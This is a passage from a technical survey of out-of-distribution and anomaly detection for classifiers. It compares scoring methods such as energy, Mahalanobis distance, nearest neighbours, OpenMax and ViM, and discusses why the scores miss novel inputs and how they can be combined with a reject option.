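A point in a sparse region takes few cuts to isolate. If r is 12, a point with an average depth of 12 scores 0.5 and one with an average depth of 4 scores 0.79. Diers and Pigorsch (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* that the computation grows only linearly with the size of the data set, a major advantage over nearest-neighbour methods. The method's weakness is that each cut uses one feature, so a point like (3, −2) in the Gaussian example, unusual only in its combination of values, is harder to isolate than one with an extreme value on a single axis.

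### Reconstruction

Reconstruction methods compress an input and then try to restore it, as Pomerleau's driving network did with images of the road. With an encoder E and a decoder D, the score is

A(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖.

The simplest version is principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the training data vary most. In the Gaussian example, keeping one direction means replacing each point with the nearest point on a sloping line through the mean. The point (3, −2) lies 2.4 units from that line, while the standard deviation of this error in the fitted Gaussian is 0.7.

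ChemCam, an instrument on a Mars rover, fires a laser at rocks up to 7 metres away and records 6,144 bands of the resulting spectrum. Dietterich describes a system that fits principal components only to the spectra scientists have labelled uninteresting, then shows them the spectrum with the largest reconstruction error. This quickly finds interesting samples.

A large reconstruction error is good evidence that an input is unfamiliar, but a small error is weaker evidence that it is familiar. For example, a point a hundred units out along the sloping line would have no reconstruction error, even though no training data lies near it. A method that reconstructs every detail of the input is also sensitive to details that don't matter for the label.

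### The Emmott benchmark

Emmott and colleagues compared methods from these families in a project that began in 2013. Most papers on anomaly detection had tested their methods on only a few data sets, often private or very easy ones. Emmott's team took 19 classification data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, and designated one or more classes in each as anomalies. They varied how common the anomalies were, how hard they were to distinguish, how tightly they clustered, and how many irrelevant features the data contained. With 20 copies of each configuration, they had 11,888 usable benchmarks.

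The team ran eight detectors and used a statistical model of the AUROC results to separate the effect of the detector from the effects of the data. According to Dietterich, nearest neighbours and isolation forest did best, while the one-class SVM and support vector data description did worst. A plausible reason is that the last two depend heavily on the kernel width, which a designer must set without examples of anomalies.

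This ranking applied to tables of hand-chosen features, such as measurements and counts. It is now mainly of historical interest for images and text, where the choice of feature space often matters more than the choice of detector.

### Why raw pixels are a poor space

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and moving the camera slightly can change nearly all of them. The distance between two photographs' pixel values depends heavily on background, lighting and position. Ruff and colleagues give the example that photographs of a dog and a cat with similar fur can be closer in pixel values than photographs of two different breeds of cat. Similarly, a photograph of a stonefly on a white tray may be closer to one of a pebble on the same tray than to one of a stonefly on a dark tray.

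Dietterich concludes that designers should first find a space in which images with similar content lie close together, and estimate density there. A trained classifier provides one, because it has learned to separate classes despite changes in background and position. Its encoder turns the input x into a feature vector z. Its output layer then computes a raw score, or logit, for each class k,

ℓₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ,

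and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). A designer can compute an anomaly score at any of these stages. Diers and Pigorsch use the last, fitting an isolation forest to the probabilities a network assigns to held-out familiar images.

### Scores from the network's outputs

The simplest output score is based on the maximum softmax probability:

A(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ.

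Thresholding the largest class probability, maxₖ pₖ, is the same as applying Chow's rule to the network's estimated probabilities. A variant thresholds their entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is highest when all classes are equally probable.

The maximum logit score leaves out the softmax step, so A(x) = −maxₖ ℓₖ. The energy score uses all the logits:

A(x) = −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ).

When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is close to minus that logit. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how it relates to the softmax score:

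log maxₖ pₖ = maxₖ ℓₖ − log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ).

The softmax score depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (9, 2, 2) and (4, −3, −3) both give a top probability of 0.998, but their energies are −9.0 and −4.0. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on ten classes of small photographs gave a familiar image a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

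For the same network, energy lowered the missed alarm rate from 51% to 33% at a false alarm rate of 5%, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so energy should follow the density of the training data. The connection is loose because the standard training loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities.

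### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis method, which Lee and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2018, applies the Gaussian calculation to feature vectors. The designer computes the mean feature vector μₖ of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ for how features vary around their class means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest mean:

A(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

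*ReMaD* (2026) states the assumption that the classifier has learned to gather each class into a cluster in feature space. The shared matrix also implies that all the clusters have the same shape. A later version, Mahalanobis++, first rescales every feature vector to length 1. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that this rescaling resolves much of the method's instability on networks with many classes.

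Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption and found that the features of each class did not follow a Gaussian distribution. Their alternative has three steps:

1. Compute the feature vector of every training image and rescale it to length 1.
2. Do the same for the query.
3. Use the distance from the query to its k-th nearest training vector as A(x).

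The number of neighbours, k, was 50 for a network with ten classes and 200 for one with 100 classes. The rescaling is essential because raw feature distances from an ordinary classifier worked poorly. On the ten-class network, the average missed alarm rate at a 5% false alarm rate was 29% with nearest neighbours and 38% with the Mahalanobis method. Which method did better depended on the type of image. Nearest neighbours missed 28% of house numbers, compared with 9% for Mahalanobis, but 48% of photographs of places, compared with 84%.

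Nearest-neighbour scoring also requires storing the training vectors and searching them for each query. *ReMaD* describes this as a serious burden for large data sets, but Sun and colleagues say that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images.

### Adding a class for the unknown

OpenMax and virtual-logit matching both give the network an extra class for unfamiliar inputs without retraining it. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, which compares all of the query's logits with the pattern typical of each class. A photograph of a hammerhead shark normally also produces high logits for other sharks and for whales, so an image that produces a high logit for hammerhead alone is suspicious.

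OpenMax works as follows:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network labels correctly.
2. Measure how far those images lie from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.
3. For a query, use the fitted distribution to find how extreme its distance is from each of its ten highest-ranked classes.
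4. Reduce those classes' logits accordingly, with the largest adjustments for the highest-ranked classes, and give the total amount removed to a new "unknown" class.
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, and decline if "unknown" comes first or the top probability is below a cut-off.

Suppose the logits are 10, 2 and 1, and the query is so far from the first class's average that OpenMax reduces its logit to 4. The 6 that was removed becomes the unknown class's logit, giving that class a probability of 0.86. Bendale and Boult tested the method on 50,000 familiar images, 15,000 from unknown categories and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool networks. It handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best cut-off. They acknowledge that an unknown species of shark may produce a pattern too similar to a known one for OpenMax to reject. This is one reason for the final cut-off on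 probability.

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) is motivated by the loss of information at each stage of a network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *ViM* that softmax discards the overall size of the logits, and that the logits discard any part of the feature vector that the output weights map to zero. In a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, an input can change along at least 1,048 directions in feature space without affecting any logit. The features alone, however, lack the information in the output weights about what distinguishes the classes.

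ViM combines the two sources in three steps:

1. Find the principal subspace, which contains the directions in which training features vary most, and measure the length R(x) of the part of the query's feature vector that lies outside it.
2. Multiply R(x) by a constant c to get a virtual logit. The constant is the average top logit on training images divided by the average R, so that the two have the same scale.
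3. Add the virtual logit to the real ones and apply softmax. The anomaly score is the probability of the virtual class.

*In or Out?* (2023) follows the original recommendation of 1,000 principal directions for networks with at least 2,048 features, and 512 for those with 768 to 2,048. Wang and colleagues show that the score ranks inputs in the same order as

c × R(x) − log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ),

which is the energy score plus a penalty for features outside the usual subspace. The probability in step 3 is not the chance that an input is novel. For a typical training image, the virtual logit is about as large as the top real logit, so the "probability" is near one half. The designer therefore has to choose the threshold from data.

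### Which scores measure doubt and which measure unfamiliarity

A small artificial network with three features shows how the scores differ. Its two classes are equally common and centred on (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The logit for the first class is three times the first feature, and the logit for the second class is three times the second feature, which gives the correct class probabilities for familiar inputs. The third feature does not affect the label. For ViM, the principal subspace is the plane of the first two features, and c is about 11. The ViM column uses the combined formula above.

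| Query | Features | 1 − top probability | −Maximum logit | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of class 1 | (3, 0, 0) | 0.0001 | −9 | −9.0 | 0 | −9.0 |
| Between the classes | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 0.5 | −4.5 | −5.2 | 2.1 | −5.2 |
| Little evidence for either class | (−1, −4, 0) | 0.0001 | 3 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Unusual third feature | (3, 0, 6) | 0.0001 | −9 | −9.0 | 6.0 | 59 |

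The softmax score measures doubt between the known classes. It is high only for the second query, and it gives both unfamiliar queries the same score as a typical member of class 1. Entropy behaves the same way. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores computed from probabilities were best at separating right from wrong answers on familiar images, as expected from measures of doubt.

The Mahalanobis distance measures unfamiliarity. It is high for the last two queries, but the ambiguous query's distance of 2.1 is within the normal range for three features. Nearest neighbours in feature space and the five classic families also measure unfamiliarity. In a real network, distance scores separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones less cleanly, because an ambiguous image may fall in a nearly empty gap between two tight clusters and also score high.

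Maximum logit and energy scores rise when the classes compete and rise further when the evidence for every class is weak, but they miss the last query because its logits are normal. ViM responds to both conditions and is also sensitive to that query. OpenMax adds a measure of unfamiliarity and a cut-off for doubt, but it measures unfamiliarity as distance between logits, so it would also accept the last query.

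### Vision-language models

Recent work often starts from a model not trained for the task at hand. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of length 1 in the same space. *NegRefine* (2025) explains how to use CLIP to build a classifier from class names alone. A user writes a sentence such as "This is a dog" for each class, and the system picks the class whose sentence has the vector most similar to the image's.

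An early anomaly score for such a system, maximum concept matching, applies softmax to these similarities and uses one minus the largest value. Like the ordinary softmax score, it only compares the known classes with one another. A method called NegLabel supplies something else to compare them with. As *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes, it searches a large collection of words for "negative" labels, which are those least similar to the known class names. *ClusterMine* (2025) gives the general form of the score. If s(x, y) is the similarity between image x and label y, and T is a temperature that sets how sharply the score responds to differences, then

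A(x) = 1 − Σ_known exp(s(x, y)/T) / [Σ_known exp(s(x, y)/T) + Σ_negative exp(s(x, y)/T)].

Suppose the known labels are "stonefly" and "mayfly" and the negative ones include "pebble" and "leaf". A photograph of a pebble might have similarities of 0.22 and 0.21 to the known labels, and 0.27 and 0.23 to the negative ones. With T = 0.01, maximum concept matching gives "stonefly" a probability of 0.73, so the anomaly score is 0.27. When the negative labels are included, the known ones together get less than 1% of the total probability, so the score is 0.99.

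The method divides the negative labels into random groups, computes a score with each, and averages the results, so a negative label that happens to match familiar images can distort only its own group's score. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps this grouping but changes how the labels are selected. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* addresses an inconsistency in the original method, which selects labels by comparing text with text but computes the final score by comparing images with text.

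This score measures whether an image fits the user's list of classes better than it fits other descriptions, so the task defines the region of competence rather than CLIP's training data. The method is less suited to detecting an unknown stonefly, because searching for labels unlike the known ones tends to exclude the labels of the stonefly's closest relatives.

### Text classifiers built on language models

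Intent detection, a common text task, sorts a customer's messages into categories such as "cancel order" or "change address". A language model turns each message into a vector, or embedding, to which the designer can apply the same scores as for images. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) applies Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and ViM to embeddings of questions put to a system that answers from a fixed collection of documents.

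*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) builds a gate on MiniLM, a small language model. People express one intent in very different ways, so a single average per intent might fall between the groups of messages that people actually send. The gate therefore represents each intent by several clusters, each with a centre c and a radius r learned from the training messages. For a message with embedding e, the score is

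A(x) = min over all clusters of d(e, c) / r,

where d is the distance from the embedding to the centre. The gate declines when the score is above 1, which means the message lies outside every cluster. If a message is 2.4 units from a cluster of radius 3 and 1.8 units from one of radius 1.5, the ratios are 0.8 and 1.2, and the gate accepts it. A separate classifier then picks the intent.

The distance d is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of each coordinate but ignores correlations. It is much easier to estimate from limited data than the full version, but in the Gaussian example it would reduce the distance of (3, −2) from 3.8 to 2.2.

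The full covariance matrix is hard to estimate from few examples. With five messages for each of ten intents and an embedding of 768 numbers, the usual estimate has no variation in most directions, so it has no inverse. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) traces the method's poor results in such cases to the covariance estimate and replaces it with a shrinkage estimate. Shrinkage blends the usual estimate with a simpler matrix, such as one with equal spread in every direction, so that the result has an inverse.

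For longer texts, a method must also combine the vectors that a language model produces for each token, or piece of a word. Averaging them can hide an anomaly, since two tokens that depart from the norm in opposite directions cancel out. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token. The paper tests this on models that generate text rather than classify it. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the missed alarm rate fell from 28% to 5% for a summarisation model, but only from 77% to 70% for an English-to-French translation model.

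## Why anomaly scores miss some unfamiliar inputs

Most neural-network anomaly scores use the features or outputs of a network that learned to tell the known classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is a basic flaw, which no better formula can repair. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training gives a classifier a reason to learn only those features that help to separate the known classes.
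2. An OOD input may share those features with a known class, however different it looks to a person.
3. Any score computed from the features, or from the logits and probabilities that derive from them, will then be normal.
4. Such scores therefore measure whether an input has unusual features, or whether the choice between known classes is in doubt. Neither is the probability that the input comes from another distribution.

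Training a network to separate cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. If a dog matches the features the network uses to identify trucks, the network will label it a truck with high confidence.

The third step is certain, because any score computed only from the feature vector is the same for two inputs that share that vector. The first step is easier to dispute. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, points out that naming one of k classes takes only about log₂ k bits, or three bits for eight classes, so a classifier can discard nearly everything else in a photograph. But a network may keep more than its task requires, so experiments are needed to find out how often a real network maps an unfamiliar input to normal-looking features.

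### Missing and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 95% of test images correctly. When it was given photographs of dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks. These tests are favourable cases for the argument, because a network can tell two or three classes apart without learning much about animals.

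The researchers also tested four larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network they built an oracle, a detector trained on features from both familiar and OOD images. Building one in practice would require examples of the OOD inputs it will face. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet photographs from those in ImageNet-OOD, a collection of similar photographs from other classes. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because their oracle is a linear classifier and a more flexible one might do better.

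A distance score may miss a novel class even when the features contain enough information to detect it. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a novel class differs from the training data only in having a mean 3 units higher on one feature. Distance along that feature alone would give an AUROC of 0.97. The Mahalanobis distance over all 512 features gives only about 0.58, because random variation in the other 511 obscures the difference.

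Li and colleagues measured this effect by using OOD images to choose which directions in feature space to keep. Computing the Mahalanobis distance from only the most relevant directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD collection did not carry over to others. The 32 directions that helped one network most with ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting close-up photographs of textures and photographs of plants and animals. A designer who has only familiar data can't tell which directions to keep.

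Scores that use the logits or probabilities can also flag a familiar input as unfamiliar because the network is unsure of its label. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label may be reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. The opposite failure occurred with photographs of striped textures, where a standard network was so confident that the scores did no better than chance.

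Across 14 networks and three collections of OOD images, the score based on the highest class probability accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average at a false alarm rate of 5%. The maximum logit, entropy and energy scores each accepted more than 60%. A random score would accept 95%, so all four scores are better than chance, but they still miss most OOD images.

### How much a better score could recover

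Garrepalli's experiments separate the losses due to the score from those due to the features. He trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and held back the other four, then did the same with 80 and 20 classes from CIFAR-100. He compared three detectors:

| Detector | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, ordinary features | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle, ordinary features | 0.905 | 0.789 |
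| Oracle, features trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

The oracle was a random forest of 1,000 trees, trained on labelled examples of the known and held-back classes. The first row shows what a designer can achieve in practice. The second shows how much information about novelty the ordinary features contain, and the third shows what the same type of network can do if it is also trained on the held-back classes.

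On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit falls 0.224 short of a perfect AUROC. A better score could recover 0.129 and better features another 0.082. On CIFAR-100, the shortfall is 0.283, but the two improvements together could recover only 0.092. Most of the error there remains even when the network has trained on the "novel" classes, so their absence from training can't be the main cause. The network classified even the known classes poorly, with about 56% accuracy. Garrepalli also suggests that as the number of known classes grows, a novel class is more likely to share features with one of them, and these shared features may hide its new features.

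Classic anomaly detectors did worse than the maximum logit on the same features. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.44, which is worse than chance, and the isolation forest reached 0.59 and 0.51 respectively. The detectors' good performance on tables of hand-chosen measurements evidently does not carry over to a classifier's features.

Garrepalli concludes that researchers should concentrate on better scores, since the features contain information that current scores miss. The results on irrelevant features suggest that practical detectors may be unable to use much of this information. His oracle learned which features to use from examples of the held-back classes, which a practical detector doesn't have.

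In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) reports the same kind of gap in text, scanned documents and images. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with OOD examples had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, but detectors fitted only to familiar data usually scored lower. The gap was almost zero for house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for most novel classes that resembled the known ones. It reached 0.29 for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. Balachandran proves why this happens in a simple case. If a novel class has the same spread as the familiar data but a different average, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depends only on the size of the difference relative to that spread, so the detector can't use the direction of the difference.

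Balachandran also found that an apparent failure can come from a mistake in the test. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents in which memos counted as OOD. But the training data included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

### The familiarity hypothesis

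A classifier's logits can detect novel classes even if its training did not require it to learn their features. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed that the maximum logit works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, and only to a small extent by detecting new ones. They call this the familiarity hypothesis. A photograph of a novel object tends to activate fewer of the features that count towards any known class, so its highest logit is usually lower.

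The arrangement of feature vectors fits this account. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images from known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images from held-back classes strongly activated only about six. Dietterich shows that images from novel classes tend to stay near the centre of feature space, although some overlap with the known classes. Training moves each known class outward into its own cluster, but nothing in training encourages this for classes it doesn't include.

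Dietterich and Guyer tested the hypothesis more directly with photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They trained a network on eight classes and held back seven. They blurred only the object in each photograph to find the features that responded to it. They then calculated how much each feature lowered the logit of a novel image compared with the average for a known class. In the image with the highest anomaly score, the weak response of features that normally signal a known object lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that normally have low activity when the object is present lowered it by 1.1, and the other object-related features lowered it by 0.2. The first group also accounted for nearly all the variation in anomaly scores between images.

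If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a known object should make it look novel. When the researchers blurred the known objects but left the novel ones sharp, the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540. This is weaker evidence than the feature analysis, because a heavily blurred object would also get a high anomaly score under many other explanations.

A second prediction was that the maximum logit should do better than the Mahalanobis distance, which gives weight to features that are irrelevant to the class in question. With six known and four novel CIFAR-10 classes, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.60 for the Mahalanobis distance. The maximum logit doesn't have this advantage on every kind of OOD input. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance did well on house numbers, which differ from the training photographs in general appearance as well as content.

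The hypothesis also explains some errors that might surprise a user. If a photograph contains a known insect and an unknown one, the known insect alone can produce a high logit, and the gate will accept the photograph. Locating each insect first and scoring it separately would help. A known insect half hidden under a leaf may get a high anomaly score because some of its usual features are missing. An unknown stonefly with most of a known one's features may get a low score. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for this last error, in which a classifier confidently mistakes a novel class for a similar known one. People can also deliberately construct inputs that look familiar to a detector.

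### Why density models can rate unfamiliar inputs as likely

Density models, which learn how common different inputs are instead of how to separate labels, can also be poor detectors of OOD inputs, even when their density estimates are perfect. Deep generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data well enough to produce new examples, can give some OOD images a higher density than the training images. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes this mainly to errors in the models' estimates.

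If a share α of queries is OOD, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a query x is OOD as

[α / (1 − α)] × p(x | OOD) / p(x | in-distribution).

A density model estimates only the denominator of the last fraction, which is how common an input is among familiar data. An input that is rare among familiar data is probably still familiar if it is even rarer among OOD inputs. One that is fairly common among familiar data may still be OOD if it is much more common among OOD inputs.

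Li and colleagues illustrate this with one feature. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A very bad model, centred far to the left of all the data, gives higher anomaly scores to inputs further to the right, and its AUROC is 0.92. But if the OOD inputs were centred on −2 instead, the bad model's AUROC would be 0.08, while the perfect model's would still be 0.86. The best detector depends on where the OOD inputs lie, which can't be determined from familiar data.

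Density also depends on the coordinates used to describe an input. Suppose the insects in a training set have lengths spread evenly between 1 and 10 millimetres. A specimen 1 millimetre long then has the same density as one of 10 millimetres. If the designer instead records the cube of the length, as a rough measure of volume, the density at length x becomes proportional to 1/(3x²). The density at 1 millimetre is now 100 times the density at 10, so a gate will give the large specimen a much higher anomaly score even though the insects are the same. A ratio of two densities at the same input avoids this problem, because the factor 1/(3x²) appears in both and cancels.

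In high dimensions, an input can have the highest possible density and still be unlike nearly all the training data. If 100 independent features each follow a standard bell curve, almost every training input lies about 10 units from the centre, but the density peaks at the centre, where it is about 5 × 10²¹ times as high as it is at that distance.

Some researchers propose measuring typicality instead, for example by checking whether an input is about as far from the centre as training inputs usually are. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property the designer checks. The average of the 100 features is close to 0 for training inputs and exactly 0 at the centre, so an input at the centre looks typical by that measure.

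A density model can also be accurate about differences that don't matter to the user. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model of breeds will therefore tend to rate every dog as more anomalous than every cat, which doesn't help a user who wants to find animals that are neither.

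Experiments confirm that a better density model is not always a better detector. The Mahalanobis score is equivalent to a density model with one bell curve per class. Li and colleagues gradually replaced this model's measured covariance matrix with one that had equal spread in every direction. The model fit the familiar data progressively worse, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also tested a modern image generator trained on ImageNet. It detected photographs of plants and animals fairly well but failed badly with textures, because it could often reconstruct them accurately without having trained on them. This is probably because such models learn a lot about local pixel patterns, which many kinds of image share.

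Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection of out-of-distribution inputs without assumptions about which of those inputs matter. This applies to every anomaly score, so designers need to work out which assumptions they can justify.

### Tests of the proposed remedies

Outlier exposure adds examples of unfamiliar inputs to the training of the classifier. The network learns to label familiar images as usual and to give equal probabilities to every class on the outliers. The training loss is

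average loss on familiar images + α × average loss on outliers,

where α here sets the weight of the outliers, and the loss on an outlier is lowest when all the class probabilities are equal.

Li and colleagues tested this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, using a large collection of other photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most collections of novel classes but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from photographs. The network also became less accurate on familiar images, and its accuracy on altered or differently sourced images of the known classes fell by more than 10%. Training it to be unsure about a wide range of images evidently made it less able to handle harmless changes. A designer who expects both new cameras and new species would have to weigh this loss against the better detection.

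A related remedy is to add a class for "anything else" and train the classifier with examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it did poorly with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class worked only for inputs similar to its training examples.

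This limitation matters less when the same kinds of foreign item recur. BugID's builders could photograph pebbles, leaves and some of the common insects outside the 54 taxa, then train an extra class on those photographs. That class would probably catch much of the debris, but it could still miss a rare species that closely resembles a known one. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to collect representative examples in many settings, such as self-driving cars, where the unfamiliar inputs differ each time.

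Dietterich and Guyer's third way to use extra data was to train the network to recognise additional classes by name. They chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as novel, and used the other 80 as additional training classes. The AUROC of the maximum logit, computed over the ten known classes only, rose from 0.757 to 0.886. This fits the argument about missing features, because a network that must separate 90 classes has to learn more distinctions than one that separates ten. However, the method requires labels for the additional images.

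Ensembles combine several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The usual justification is that disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right due to limited data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, states that OOD detection requires accurate estimates of this uncertainty. Li and colleagues argue, however, that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates, until all plausible models agree, even though OOD inputs can still arrive. In their experiment, a classifier that represented uncertainty about its output layer got worse at detecting OOD inputs as its training set grew, and ended up close to an ordinary classifier.

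That experiment varied only the output layer and kept the features fixed. Separately trained networks may learn different features, and one may respond to something the others do not. Dietterich and Guyer similarly expect ensembles to help substantially only if their members learn different features.

Larger pretrained models miss clearly fewer unfamiliar inputs, but they still miss many. On ImageNet-OOD, at a false alarm rate of 5%, a detector using the maximum logit accepted 80% of OOD images with a standard older network and 45% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet. Even an oracle trained on the larger network's features had an AUROC below 0.95.

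Some of the gains from pretraining come from earlier exposure to the test classes. Several networks in the study were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the classes in ImageNet-OOD, and they detected those classes much better than other networks with similar accuracy. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of how these networks would handle classes absent from their pretraining data. Users still benefit, however, if the pretraining data includes the kinds of input from outside the classifier's classes that are likely to arrive.

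### Replies to the argument

Better classifiers tend to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, so ordinary progress in classification may solve much of the problem. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on known classes with the AUROC for detecting novel ones. Across three training methods and several small image collections, the correlation was 0.95. Part of this must come from differences in difficulty between the collections, since an easy one tends to produce high figures for both. But the relationship also held among different types of network trained on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.88 for novel classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within a single family of networks, the correlation was at least 0.99.

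Vaze and colleagues used this finding to improve the simplest methods. With longer training, more varied training images and the maximum logit as the score, an ordinary classifier matched or beat the best specialised methods on four of six standard benchmarks. Several elaborate detectors had apparently looked better than this baseline because researchers had not trained it well.

Their explanation is that more accurate classifiers should also be better calibrated, which makes low confidence a better sign that an input belongs to none of the known classes. The last step is doubtful, because a classifier can be well calibrated on known classes and still give high confidence to inputs from a novel one. Li and colleagues also find that accuracy and detection generally improve together, although the relationship becomes less regular once ImageNet accuracy passes about 75%. The two papers are compatible,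 since better classifiers learn more useful features but even the best ones tested still accept many novel inputs.

Another reply is that a reject option needs to identify wrong answers, not OOD inputs. The test by Zhu and colleagues also relies on this idea. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued for it in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, before Li and colleagues published their criticism. They gave a CIFAR-10 classifier progressively brighter versions of its test images. Its accuracy was 94% on the originals, 80% when they doubled the brightness setting, and 38% when they quadrupled it. There is no obvious brightness at which the images become OOD. If the doubled images count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector would decline all of them, including the 80% that the classifier labels correctly.

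Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on 27 collections of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which included novel classes, altered images and images designed to fool the classifier. They found that excellent OOD detection results could give a false impression of safety, and that the best OOD detector was not always the best at catching the classifier's errors. Detectors also improved when the researchers fitted them without the training images that the classifier mislabelled, so that they did not learn to treat those images as safe.

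This reply weakens some of the evidence against anomaly scores. One of the language tests by Li and colleagues used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a second collection, which is no better than chance. But the second collection uses the same three labels, so the model may label many of those pairs correctly, in which case accepting them would be right. Declining a familiar photograph that shows several objects may also be sensible if the classifier is likely to choose the wrong one.

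The reply doesn't work for novel classes. Any label the classifier gives an input from a novel class is wrong, so accepting that input is a failure by either standard. The objection about missing features therefore still mostly holds for a system like BugID, where novel classes are the main concern.

A good OOD score may not catch errors on familiar inputs. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) derives the best possible rule for each task. To catch errors on familiar inputs, the system should decline when the probability of the top class is low, as in Chow's rule. To catch OOD inputs, it should decline when the input's density among familiar data is low relative to its density among OOD inputs. The two rules reject different regions, and the paper finds that methods designed for OOD detection often make it harder to separate right answers from wrong ones on familiar data. *Typicalness-Aware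 Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) also finds OOD methods poorly suited to predicting errors. A system that has to catch both kinds of failure therefore needs to combine the top-class probability with the density ratio.

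## Combining the anomaly score with the classifier's own doubt

A rule that combines class probabilities with an anomaly score needs both for the same query, and some systems supply only one. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three architectures by how the classifier connects to the rejector, the part that decides whether to decline.

### Three architectures

The gate described for BugID is a separated rejector. This design is the easiest of the three to add, and its refusals are easy to explain because it rejects queries only for being unfamiliar. But since it uses no information from the classifier, designers normally use it only for novelty rejection. A separated rejector will accept a photograph that hides the mark distinguishing two genera of stonefly if the training set contains many such photographs.

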